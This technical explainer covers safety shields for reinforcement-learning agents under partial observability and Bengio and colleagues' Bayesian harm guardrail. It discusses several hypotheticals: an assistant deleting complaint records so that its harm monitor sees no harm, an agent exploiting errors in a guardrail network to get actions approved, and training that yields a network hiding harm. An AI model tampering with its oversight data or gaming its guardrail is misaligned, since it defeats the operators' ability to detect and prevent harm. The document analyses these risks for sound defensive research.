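Carr and colleagues combine a limit with a goal. The designer lists some states to avoid and others to reach. A support is *winning* if some policy, using only past actions and observations, enters the avoid states with probability zero and reaches the goal with probability one. A shield is a function $\nu$ that assigns a set of allowed actions to each support. For every winning support $B$, it must satisfy

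$$a \in \nu(B) \ \Rightarrow\ \text{every support that can follow } B \text{ and } a \text{ is winning}.$$

This is the earlier shield for visible states, with sets of states in place of single states. In the boat example, the shield blocks drifting because both positions of the waterfall would still be possible at the fork, and that support isn't winning. It permits mooring, and it also permits drifting once the crew has walked ahead to look.

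Whether a support is winning doesn't depend on how likely each of its states is. A one-in-a-billion chance of entering an avoid state disqualifies a policy just as a 50% chance would, because both are above zero. Eventually reaching the goal doesn't depend on the exact probabilities either. If opening the window clears the gas with probability $p$ each time, the chance that gas remains after $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$, which tends to zero whether $p$ is 0.9 or 0.01.

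So nobody has to estimate how common gas leaks are. But the shield also does not take into account even overwhelming evidence that there is no leak. Suppose the sensor misses gas 10% of the time, independently on each sniff, and never gives a false alarm. If the chance of a leak starts at 10%, three silent readings reduce it to about 1 in 9,000, and six reduce it to about 1 in 9 million. G is still possible, so the shield never permits the switch. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, consider support-based shields sound but sometimes too conservative to be usable, and work with bounds on the probabilities instead.

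### What the model must contain

The shield's guarantee depends on the true state always being in the support. The true state starts there and stays there through each update as long as the model includes every transition and observation that can occur. If one is missing, the true state can drop out of the support. For example, if the designer wrongly assumes that the sensor never misses gas, a silent reading in a cellar full of gas leaves the support as {C}, and the shield permits the switch.

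Extra transitions are less harmful. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield that only has to avoid bad states still works if its model contains transitions that never happen. These only make the shield stricter. If the shield must also preserve a route to the goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because otherwise the route might depend on one that never happens. For example, if a cellar's window is painted shut, a shield whose model includes fresh air coming in would keep the robot safe but might leave it in the dark permanently.

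A wrong model can also leave the support empty. Suppose the designer rules out gas and assumes that clean air never triggers the sensor. If the sensor goes off, no possible state remains. A simple test that blocks an action only if it could fail in some possible state will then pass every action, so the software needs a separate alarm for an empty support, like the shield for the hot-water tank.

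### Deadlock and reaching the goal

The definition of a shield restricts what it may allow but doesn't require it to allow anything, so a shield that blocked every action would satisfy it. Carr and colleagues warn that shields built only to avoid bad states can cause such deadlocks. Junges and colleagues call an invariant set of supports *deadlock-free*. Staying inside such a set is enough for safety, but a robot can do that by remaining in the cellar and never trying anything.

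They call a set *productive* if it also contains a path from each of its supports to the goal. Carr and colleagues use shields of this kind, which also block actions that lead to dead ends, where the agent would be safe but could never reach the goal.

Even so, the agent could sniff forever without touching the switch. The theorem therefore requires a *fair* policy, which means that the agent keeps trying every allowed action in any situation that keeps recurring. A policy that gives every allowed action a fixed positive probability is fair. With a fair policy, the agent reaches the goal with probability one, but the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

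### How hard the computation is

A model with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ nonempty sets of states, so 37 states give about 137 billion. Observations exclude many of these sets, but the number is still exponential in the worst case. Deciding whether a support is winning is *EXPTIME-complete*, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time on some models. The agent may also need exponentially large memory.

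Finding the policy with the highest expected reward is even harder. There are infinitely many beliefs, and no algorithm can solve this problem for every POMDP, even if all the probabilities are known. Whether the agent can be certain of staying safe is decidable, because it depends only on each belief's support, the set of states with nonzero probability, and there are finitely many such sets.

Junges and colleagues' program uses a solver for logical formulas to look for simple strategies, such as "always go north when the surroundings look like this", without listing all the supports. When it finds a strategy that works from some support, it adds a shortcut to the model from that support to the goal, so that later searches can build on the strategy. The program may stop before it has found every winning support, which makes the shield stricter than necessary but still sound. The program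 worked on models with billions of supports.

### Results in six grid worlds

Carr and colleagues tested shields on six small grid worlds in which the agent has limited or unreliable information about its surroundings:

| Environment | Task | States | Time to compute the shield (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Cross a maze of traps from an unknown start | 37 | 2 |
| Refuel | Cross a grid without a collision or an empty battery | 270 | 6 |
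| Rocks | Collect and deliver a valuable rock, not a dangerous one | 331 | 19 |
| Evade | Reach an exit before a faster robot arrives | 4,232 | 142 |
| Intercept | Meet a robot before it leaves the grid | 4,705 | 116 |
| Avoid | Reach a corner while keeping away from patrols | 5,976 | 167 |

They trained agents with five learning algorithms. For the simplest, REINFORCE, they counted violations over 5,000 episodes. An episode could contain at most one violation, and these are averages over the six environments:

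| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent broke the rules in 63% of training episodes. The zero rates with a shield follow from the theorem, because the shield's model matched the simulation.

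Carr and colleagues also gave unshielded agents the belief support as an extra input. This *state estimation* often sped up learning but didn't prevent violations. An agent that knows which states it might be in still has to learn which actions are dangerous there, usually by trying them.

Without a shield, an agent that is unsure of its position may also take a bad gamble. In Obstacle, reaching the exit earns 1,000 points and hitting a trap loses 1,000. One trained agent could not tell which of two columns of the grid it was in. It valued a move south at 784 points, more than any other move, though it valued the same move at −456 when it knew that it was in the second column. It went south twice and hit a trap. A shield would have blocked the move because it was unsafe from one of the agent's possible positions.

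In another test, an unshielded agent received its observations, the belief support and the shield's list of allowed actions. It still did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the observations, so telling the agent which actions were safe was less effective than blocking the others.

Shields also helped agents learn. In Obstacle, an agent choosing moves at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, it reached the exit after 47 steps on average, so it received the reward it was supposed to learn from. The effect was smaller in Evade, where a random agent reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. The shield rarely restricted the agent there, and when it did, an equally good move was often available, or the agent could scan the grid to narrow down the possibilities.

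In Refuel, the shield could lower the reward when episodes ended after very few steps. It made the rover turn back to recharge whenever bad luck might leave it stranded, so an unshielded rover that risked running out of fuel got a higher reward. This disadvantage disappeared in longer episodes.

### Removing the shield after training

An operator may want to remove a shield because it is too strict or because the trained agent would be easier to analyse without it. Carr and colleagues tested two ways of removing a shield after 1,000 episodes. When they switched it off all at once, the agent had little experience of avoiding danger by itself and committed more than half as many violations as an agent that never had a shield. When they instead gradually lowered the probability of applying the shield, it still prevented most bad actions, but the agent occasionally experienced the penalty for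 one.

Phasing out the shield reduced violations by more than 99% compared with training without one. But five violations still occurred after training, so the hard guarantee holds only while the shield is always on. Carr and colleagues suggest this approach for cases where entering an avoid state is unfortunate but not critical to safety.

### Splitting a large model into parts

In Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, the computer divides the model into smaller parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computes a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so its shield can block a step into a trap next door. What happens after the agent crosses the border is up to the neighbouring shield. While the agent runs, the software filters the support into the states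 that belong to each part, $B_i$, and permits only actions that all the local shields allow:

$$\nu(B) = \bigcap_i \nu_i(B_i).$$

The theorem for this method guarantees that no permitted action leads to an avoid state, but not that there is always a permitted action. If the agent may be on either side of a border, one local shield might allow only moving up and the other only moving down, so no action is allowed by both. To help the agent finish its task, the method also gives each part a local goal, such as crossing into a neighbouring part from which the final goal is reachable.

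These are some of the computing times, with a limit of 100,000 seconds (almost 28 hours):

| Environment | States in the whole model | Whole-model shield (s) | Local shields (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 | 2 |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 | 1,504 |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | Over the limit | 860 |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Over the limit | 4,601 |

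Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu say that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could, but the state counts they list support a smaller gain. Their largest listed model has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest model for which the older method finished. They give no count for a still larger version of Evade, for which even building the whole model took too long.

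Agents with local shields also had no violations. During training, 75% of their runs succeeded, compared with 90% for agents with a whole-model shield and 25% for those without a shield. After training, the success rate was 95% with either kind of shield and 40% without one. The researchers chose the divisions by hand to fit each grid. A cellar or a file system may be harder to divide, and the researchers suggest looking for groups of states with few connections between them.

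### Histories that look alike

Control engineers studied the same problem before reinforcement learning adopted it. Lin and Wonham set out the basic condition in *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988). Recall that $L$ is the set of histories that can physically occur and $K$ the set that the designer wants to allow. Write $\text{vis}(s)$ for the part of a history $s$ that the monitor can see. The rule $K$ is *observable* if, for all allowed histories $s$ and $s'$ and every event $\sigma$,

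$$\text{vis}(s) = \text{vis}(s'),\quad s\sigma \in K,\quad s'\sigma \in L \ \Rightarrow\ s'\sigma \in K.$$

If two histories look the same to the agent, a rule must allow the same actions after both. The rule "use the switch unless there is a leak" fails this test because it allows the switch when nothing has happened and forbids it when a leak has started, and the agent cannot tell these histories apart. The rule "use the switch only after a silent sensor reading" passes if the sensor never misses gas and no leak can start after the reading.

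Ramadge and Wonham report that a monitor can enforce exactly the rule $K$ if and only if $K$ is controllable and observable. Controllability, defined earlier, concerns events that nobody can prevent, and observability concerns events that the monitor can't see.

A rule may have no largest part that passes the observability test, though it always has one that passes the controllability test. Suppose a monitor can prevent people from opening a gas tap or striking a match, but can't detect either action. It can safely allow the tap and forbid matches, or allow matches and forbid the tap. It can't combine the two rules, because it would have to allow matches until somebody opened the tap and forbid them afterwards, and it can't detect when the tap is opened. Neither rule is more permissive than the other, so the designer has to choose between them. The shields of Carr and colleagues avoid this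 conflict because they observe every action the agent takes.

*Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) describes two stricter conditions that do have a largest solution. *Normality* requires that the visible events alone determine whether a history is allowed. The monitor can then generally block only events it can see, and it may find no solution even when one exists. *Relative observability*, a newer condition, lies between normality and observability, and usually permits more than normality. Checking whether a rule is observable takes polynomial time, but constructing a monitor for an observable rule generally takes longer unless P = NP.

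Whether a solution exists can depend on where the sensors are. Su's *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* describes two warehouse cars that cross the same four sections of track and must never share any of the first three at the same time. If sensors register each car as it enters the first and last sections, a single traffic light is enough to keep the cars apart, by holding the second at the start until the first has reached the last section. If the sensors are at the first and third sections instead, Su's software finds no solution, because the monitor can't detect when the first car has left the third section and so can never safely let the second car in.

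## When the danger has to be inferred: hidden parameters and rival theories of harm

An agent can keep track of which states are still possible only if somebody has listed them in advance. The cellar had two possible states, clean air or gas. But a road can have any amount of grip, so a car's computer has to estimate it from how the car responds. In less familiar settings, designers may not even know which facts make an action dangerous, so the software has to estimate that too.

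### Learning about the road too late

Suppose the car 12 m from the wall can brake at 5 m/s² on a dry road but only at 2.5 m/s² on a wet one. With maximum braking $b$, it can stop in time from any speed up to $\sqrt{2 \times 12 \times b}$, which is about 11 m/s on the dry road and 7.7 m/s on the wet one.

If the car can't rule out a wet road, a hard guarantee limits it to 7.7 m/s. If its software instead assumes a dry road, the car may arrive at 10 m/s and only then detect that the road is wet. It needs 20 m to stop, so it has no permitted action left. Even with full braking, it hits the wall at about 6.3 m/s.

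At 10 m/s, the car has to find out whether the road is wet or dry while it is still at least 20 m from the wall. Braking at 2 m/s² wouldn't reveal the difference, because both surfaces can deliver that, so the car has to brake harder than 2.5 m/s². It can do this safely by starting to brake fully just over 20 m from the wall, because the fallback starts the same way. After half a second, its speed is 7.5 m/s if the road is dry and 8.75 m/s if it is wet. The car can then release the brakes if the road is dry, or keep braking and stop just before the wall if it is wet.

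### Estimating a hidden parameter

Kwon and colleagues built their adaptive shield for problems like this one, which they model as a constrained *hidden-parameter* Markov decision process. The next state depends on the current state, the action and a parameter $\phi$, such as friction or mass. This parameter takes a random value at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end, and the agent never observes it. Each step has a reward and a cost $C$ between 0 and 1, where 1 can stand for a violation. The agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its *average cost rate* below a limit $\delta$:

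$$\lim_{H \to \infty} \frac{1}{H}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \le \delta.$$

The shield estimates the effect of $\phi$ with a *function encoder*, which predicts the next state as a weighted sum of $k$ fixed functions:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t).$$

The functions $g_i$ are neural networks trained beforehand on 1,000 recorded episodes. While the robot runs, only the weights $b_i$ change. The software fits them to the latest transitions by least squares, which is fast because it only has to invert a $k \times k$ matrix.

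For the car's braking, one function would be enough. Let $g$ be the change in speed from half a second of full braking on a dry road, which is −2.5 m/s. If the speed falls by 1.3, 1.2 and 1.25 m/s in three successive half-seconds, the best weight is 0.5. The software then predicts half the usual braking. It doesn't need to identify rain as the cause, because the shield only uses the prediction. The policy also receives the weights as inputs, so it can adapt its driving without further training.

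The shield then filters actions drawn from the policy, using the predictions and the adaptive conformal margin described earlier. To save time, it skips the check when the nearest hazard is too far away to reach in one step. If several actions pass, it picks one at random from those with the largest predicted clearance. The agent therefore tends to stay further from hazards than it would if its actions were sampled from the policy conditioned on passing the check.

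The shield collects data for its margin during the first 100 steps of each episode and applies the margin only after that, so it has no calibrated protection when its estimate of $\phi$ rests on the least data. It also usually checks only one or two steps ahead, because longer predictions take more time and accumulate errors. Like the half-second collision test, such a short check could let the car coast until it can no longer stop, even if the estimate of the grip is perfect.

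### What the adaptive shield achieved

The researchers tested the shield on two simulated robots, called Point and Car. Each had four tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button, pushing an object and circling inside a boundary. Gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction changed from one episode to the next.

They combined the shield with a term in the training objective that discourages actions with a high long-term cost. This term doesn't change which policy is best among those that never violate the limits. They compared the result with six other safe reinforcement learning algorithms, all of which received the true hidden parameters.

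Even algorithms that were given the hidden parameters accumulated more than twice as many violations with the Point robot when the parameters varied as when they stayed fixed. Kwon and colleagues report that their combined method kept violations lower than the alternatives while earning competitive rewards. On parameters outside the training range, two of the other algorithms also had few violations but earned much less reward, and the rest gave erratic results.

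The improvement looks smaller in a test that varied how many actions the shield samples. The baseline here is RCPO, the algorithm to which the researchers added their method. These are averages over the eight combinations of robot and task:

| Method | Steps with a violation | Tasks with fewer violations than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.70% | |
| Shield, 5 samples | 1.58% | 6 of 8 |
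| Shield, 10 samples | 1.64% | 4 of 8 |
| Shield, 20 samples | 1.73% | 2 of 8 |
| Shield, 50 samples | 1.56% | 7 of 8 |

The results do not tend to improve with more samples, although more samples should give the shield a better choice. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to prediction errors and the randomness of sampling. Each setting had only three training runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

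With another base algorithm, violations on one circling task fell from 13.4% of steps to between 2.0% and 4.3%. But the training term alone reduced them to 2.2%, so the shield probably contributed little there. None of these agents came close to zero violations, although the researchers trained them with a cost limit of zero.

On unfamiliar parameters, the function encoder predicted the next state about as accurately as models that received the true values. The method also transferred to a simulated running robot with 14 hidden parameters and a speed limit, where it balanced reward and violations better than the baseline. The extra computation made episodes take 5% to 45% longer to run. The shield had to run its full check on only 7% to 29% of steps.

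The shield's theorem, described earlier, bounds only the average cost rate, which is zero for a car that hits the wall once and then drives safely forever.

### Keeping several theories of the world

A function encoder produces one estimate, and a margin around that estimate may not cover a completely different explanation of the same data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose keeping many theories of the world, checking each action before it is taken, and rejecting it if its chance of harm is too high under any plausible theory. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that testing a system in advance isn't enough, because tests are spot checks that a dangerous system may pass.

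Each theory $\tau$ assigns a probability to everything the system might observe, and a probability to harm, written $H = 1$, for every action in every context. The system starts with a *prior* $P(\tau)$, the weight it gives each theory before seeing any data. After observing data $D$, it computes the *posterior*

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D),$$

which raises the weight of theories that made the data likely.

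Suppose a car has to decide whether to take a bend at its current speed, and three theories fit its observations so far:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of leaving the road | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road is dry | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| The road is wet | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| The road is icy | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

The products add up to an average risk of about 3.6%. If the operator tolerates 5%, a check based on the average lets the car take the bend. But if there is ice on the road, the car will probably crash.

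The cautious check uses the highest risk among the plausible theories. That risk is 0.6 if the ice theory counts as plausible and 0.02 if it doesn't, so the result depends almost entirely on how the designer decides which theories are plausible.

Bengio and colleagues set the cutoff for plausibility with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They rank the theories from highest posterior to lowest, and a theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The top theory always qualifies. The wet road's share of that total is $0.25/0.95 \approx 0.26$, and the icy road's is $0.05/1 = 0.05$. The cautious bound is therefore 0.6 if $\alpha$ is at most 0.05, 0.02 if $\alpha$ is between 0.05 and 0.26, and 0.001 if $\alpha$ is higher.

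### Two bounds on the true risk

Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory. Both main bounds require the set of theories to be countable, meaning that the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Most importantly, $\tau^*$ must be in the set and have a prior greater than zero.

The simpler bound also assumes that all observations are independent draws from the same distribution, and that no two theories make identical predictions. Let $\tilde\tau$ be the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, which is the icy road in the table. With enough data,

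$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*) \le P(H=1 \mid x, \tilde\tau)$$

for a context $x$ that includes the proposed action. The proof is short. With enough independent data, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior. The theory $\tilde\tau$ then has a posterior no higher than the true theory's but a product at least as large, so its harm probability must be at least as high. However, the theorem gives no way to tell when the system has enough data.

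An acting agent rarely gets independent data, because its own choices affect what it observes next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove a general bound. If $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau\ \text{plausible}} P(H=1 \mid x, \tau)$$

at every step and for every action. (The data so far also enter each of these probabilities.) The proof relies on the fact that misleading data seldom ruin a true theory. The chance that its posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. For example, if the true theory starts at 20%, it has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping below 1%.

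This chance of failure covers the whole run, so it doesn't grow with the number of actions. But excluding the icy road at the bend requires $\alpha$ above 0.05. If the designer accepts a 10% chance that the bound fails, the true theory then needs a prior above one half. A designer who isn't already that confident has to use 0.6 and slow the car down.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a small problem in which they could compute the posterior exactly. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten options, each with ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features add to the reward. An option's average reward is the number of its features that are on the list, and each reward includes random noise. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start.

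If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. This makes high rewards dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Episodes also end after 25 steps or if the check rejects every option.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. They compared the cautious rules with a rule that used the average risk over all theories and a rule that used the true risk, which an agent would normally have to infer.

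With a small $\alpha$, the general rule rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the rule rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the rule performed much like the average, sometimes slightly better or worse. The rule for independent data was about as restrictive as the general rule with a small $\alpha$, even though the experiment violated that rule's assumptions.

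Caution reduced the agent's reward so much because the prior is spread over 1,024 lists. Each list has a prior of about 0.001, so a guarantee with a 10% chance of failure requires an $\alpha$ below 0.0001. At the intermediate settings where the agent could earn some reward, the theorem guarantees little or nothing.

Even the cheating rule led to many deaths when it tolerated a 10% risk per action, because small risks accumulate. With 25 actions at a 10% risk each, the chance of an explosion is 93%.

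In a separate test without any rejections, the researchers compared the general rule's estimates with the true risks. With large values of $\alpha$, the estimates were too high far more often than the theorem requires, but mainly for less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, these estimates were usually too low. A check can therefore seem cautious on average and still miss the more dangerous actions.

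### When the true theory is missing

The most serious weakness is the requirement that the true theory have some prior weight. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted online, points out that the bound doesn't apply if the true theory isn't in the set. For a system that acts in open-ended settings, confirming that the set contains an adequate theory amounts to solving the original safety problem.

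Requiring a countable set is a problem even for the car, because grip is continuous and a prior spread over a continuum gives each exact value zero weight. The designer can use a grid of values instead, but the true value will usually lie between two of them.

Bengio and colleagues partly answer this critique for independent data. If the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to its own. With a fine grid of grip values, the closest theory is nearly right. But if the designer left out ice, the closest theory might be the wet road, and the check would use a risk of 0.02 when the true risk is 0.6. The critique is therefore much more damaging for a general-purpose assistant than for a machine with a few unknown physical parameters.

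### Computing the posterior and defining harm

The bounds also assume that the system can compute the posterior, which is impossible for theories of any realistic size. In a forum post introducing the paper, also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of its co-authors agrees that obtaining such an "oracle" is the hard part. The co-author describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs", which is weaker than a formal proof of safety.

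Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior, so that the slow computation happens before the system is used. In the blog post, Bengio adds that such estimates can converge to the true posterior as computing power grows, without needing unlimited data. But any real network will have errors, and an agent that learns to get its actions approved may find them. The software also has to search for the most alarming plausible theory before every action, and may fail to find it.

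Very small probabilities are also a problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a similar check as part of a larger system, notes that a conditional probability is undefined if its premise has zero probability. It suggests rejecting questions whose premises are too improbable, especially if harm could result.

The 2024 paper leaves open what counts as harm. Nobody can label enough examples to cover every case, so Bengio and colleagues hope to start from a description in ordinary language and keep a probability distribution over its possible meanings. An action that is harmful under a plausible reading would then look risky. This helps with ambiguous wording but can't account for kinds of harm that the description omits.

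The cautious check may also reject too much. Some theories fit all the data and still classify harmless actions as harmful, and the paper gives no limit on how much this restricts the agent. As with the boat at the fork, two plausible theories can even combine to rule out every action. The researchers suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour could help, but a designer would still need a fallback.

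### Tampering with the record of harm

A system that learns about harm from records may also be unable to distinguish harm from the record of it. Suppose an assistant's operator measures harm by counting customer complaints. Under one theory, harm is a customer suffering a loss, and under a rival theory, it is a complaint appearing in the log. As long as the log is accurate, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much data the system collects.

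If the assistant deletes a complaint, the log shows no harm, as the rival theory predicted. The data then favour that theory, although it is wrong, and further deletions look harmless.

Bengio and colleagues reply that, with a small enough $\alpha$, both theories very probably remain plausible until the record first fails. If the true theory also classifies tampering as harm, the cautious check can reject the first attempt. A check based on the average might allow it if the rival theory has most of the weight. This protection depends on stopping the first attempt, because a successful one reduces the weight on the theory that would have blocked the next.

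### Later work on the guardrail

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the plan further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They describe a "Scientist AI", a network trained to estimate the probabilities of statements about the world, without ever being rewarded for the effects of its answers. A separate program uses the network as a guardrail.

The new guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the *log-odds* of harm by at least a set threshold, compared with staying silent. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Suppose the probability of harm is 1% if the system stays silent and 2% if it answers. The log-odds rise by 0.70, so with a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold the answer.

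This comparison doesn't penalise an answer for dangers that exist anyway, but an agent that uses it still needs a safe fallback, as the 2026 paper acknowledges.

The guardrail also compares an estimated average over theories with a threshold low enough to allow for estimation errors. In the bend example, it would start from 0.036. It therefore loses the earlier proposal's protection against harm predicted only by a plausible minority theory, unless the threshold happens to be strict enough.

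The risk from many approved answers can also add up. If ten answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4, all of them pass a threshold of 0.5. If their effects add, together they raise a 1% risk to about 36%. The researchers acknowledge that a limit on each answer doesn't limit the total risk of the sequence, and that a real deployment would need something like a shared risk budget.

Their main theorem concerns the danger that training produces a network that systematically hides harm. It states that

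$$\Pr(\text{dangerous network}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The researchers group randomly initialised networks by their score on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can increase that share. They argue that both are small because a large harm would require thousands of coordinated errors, and training never rewards a network for causing it. But they can't compute either number in practice, and the theorem assumes that a limit on the increase exists.

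The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior rather than the real world. If the data contain no evidence of ice, a network that does not account for ice is accurate by this standard. Bengio and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover errors caused by missing data.

Another objection is that a network's answers may not reflect everything it represents internally. The 2026 design requires the system to express intermediate reasoning as statements and checks that the statements' probabilities are consistent. The researchers say this only partly solves the problem, because some internal representations may have no equivalent in words.

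LawZero, the organisation where Bengio is scientific director, is trying to build the system. Its immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.
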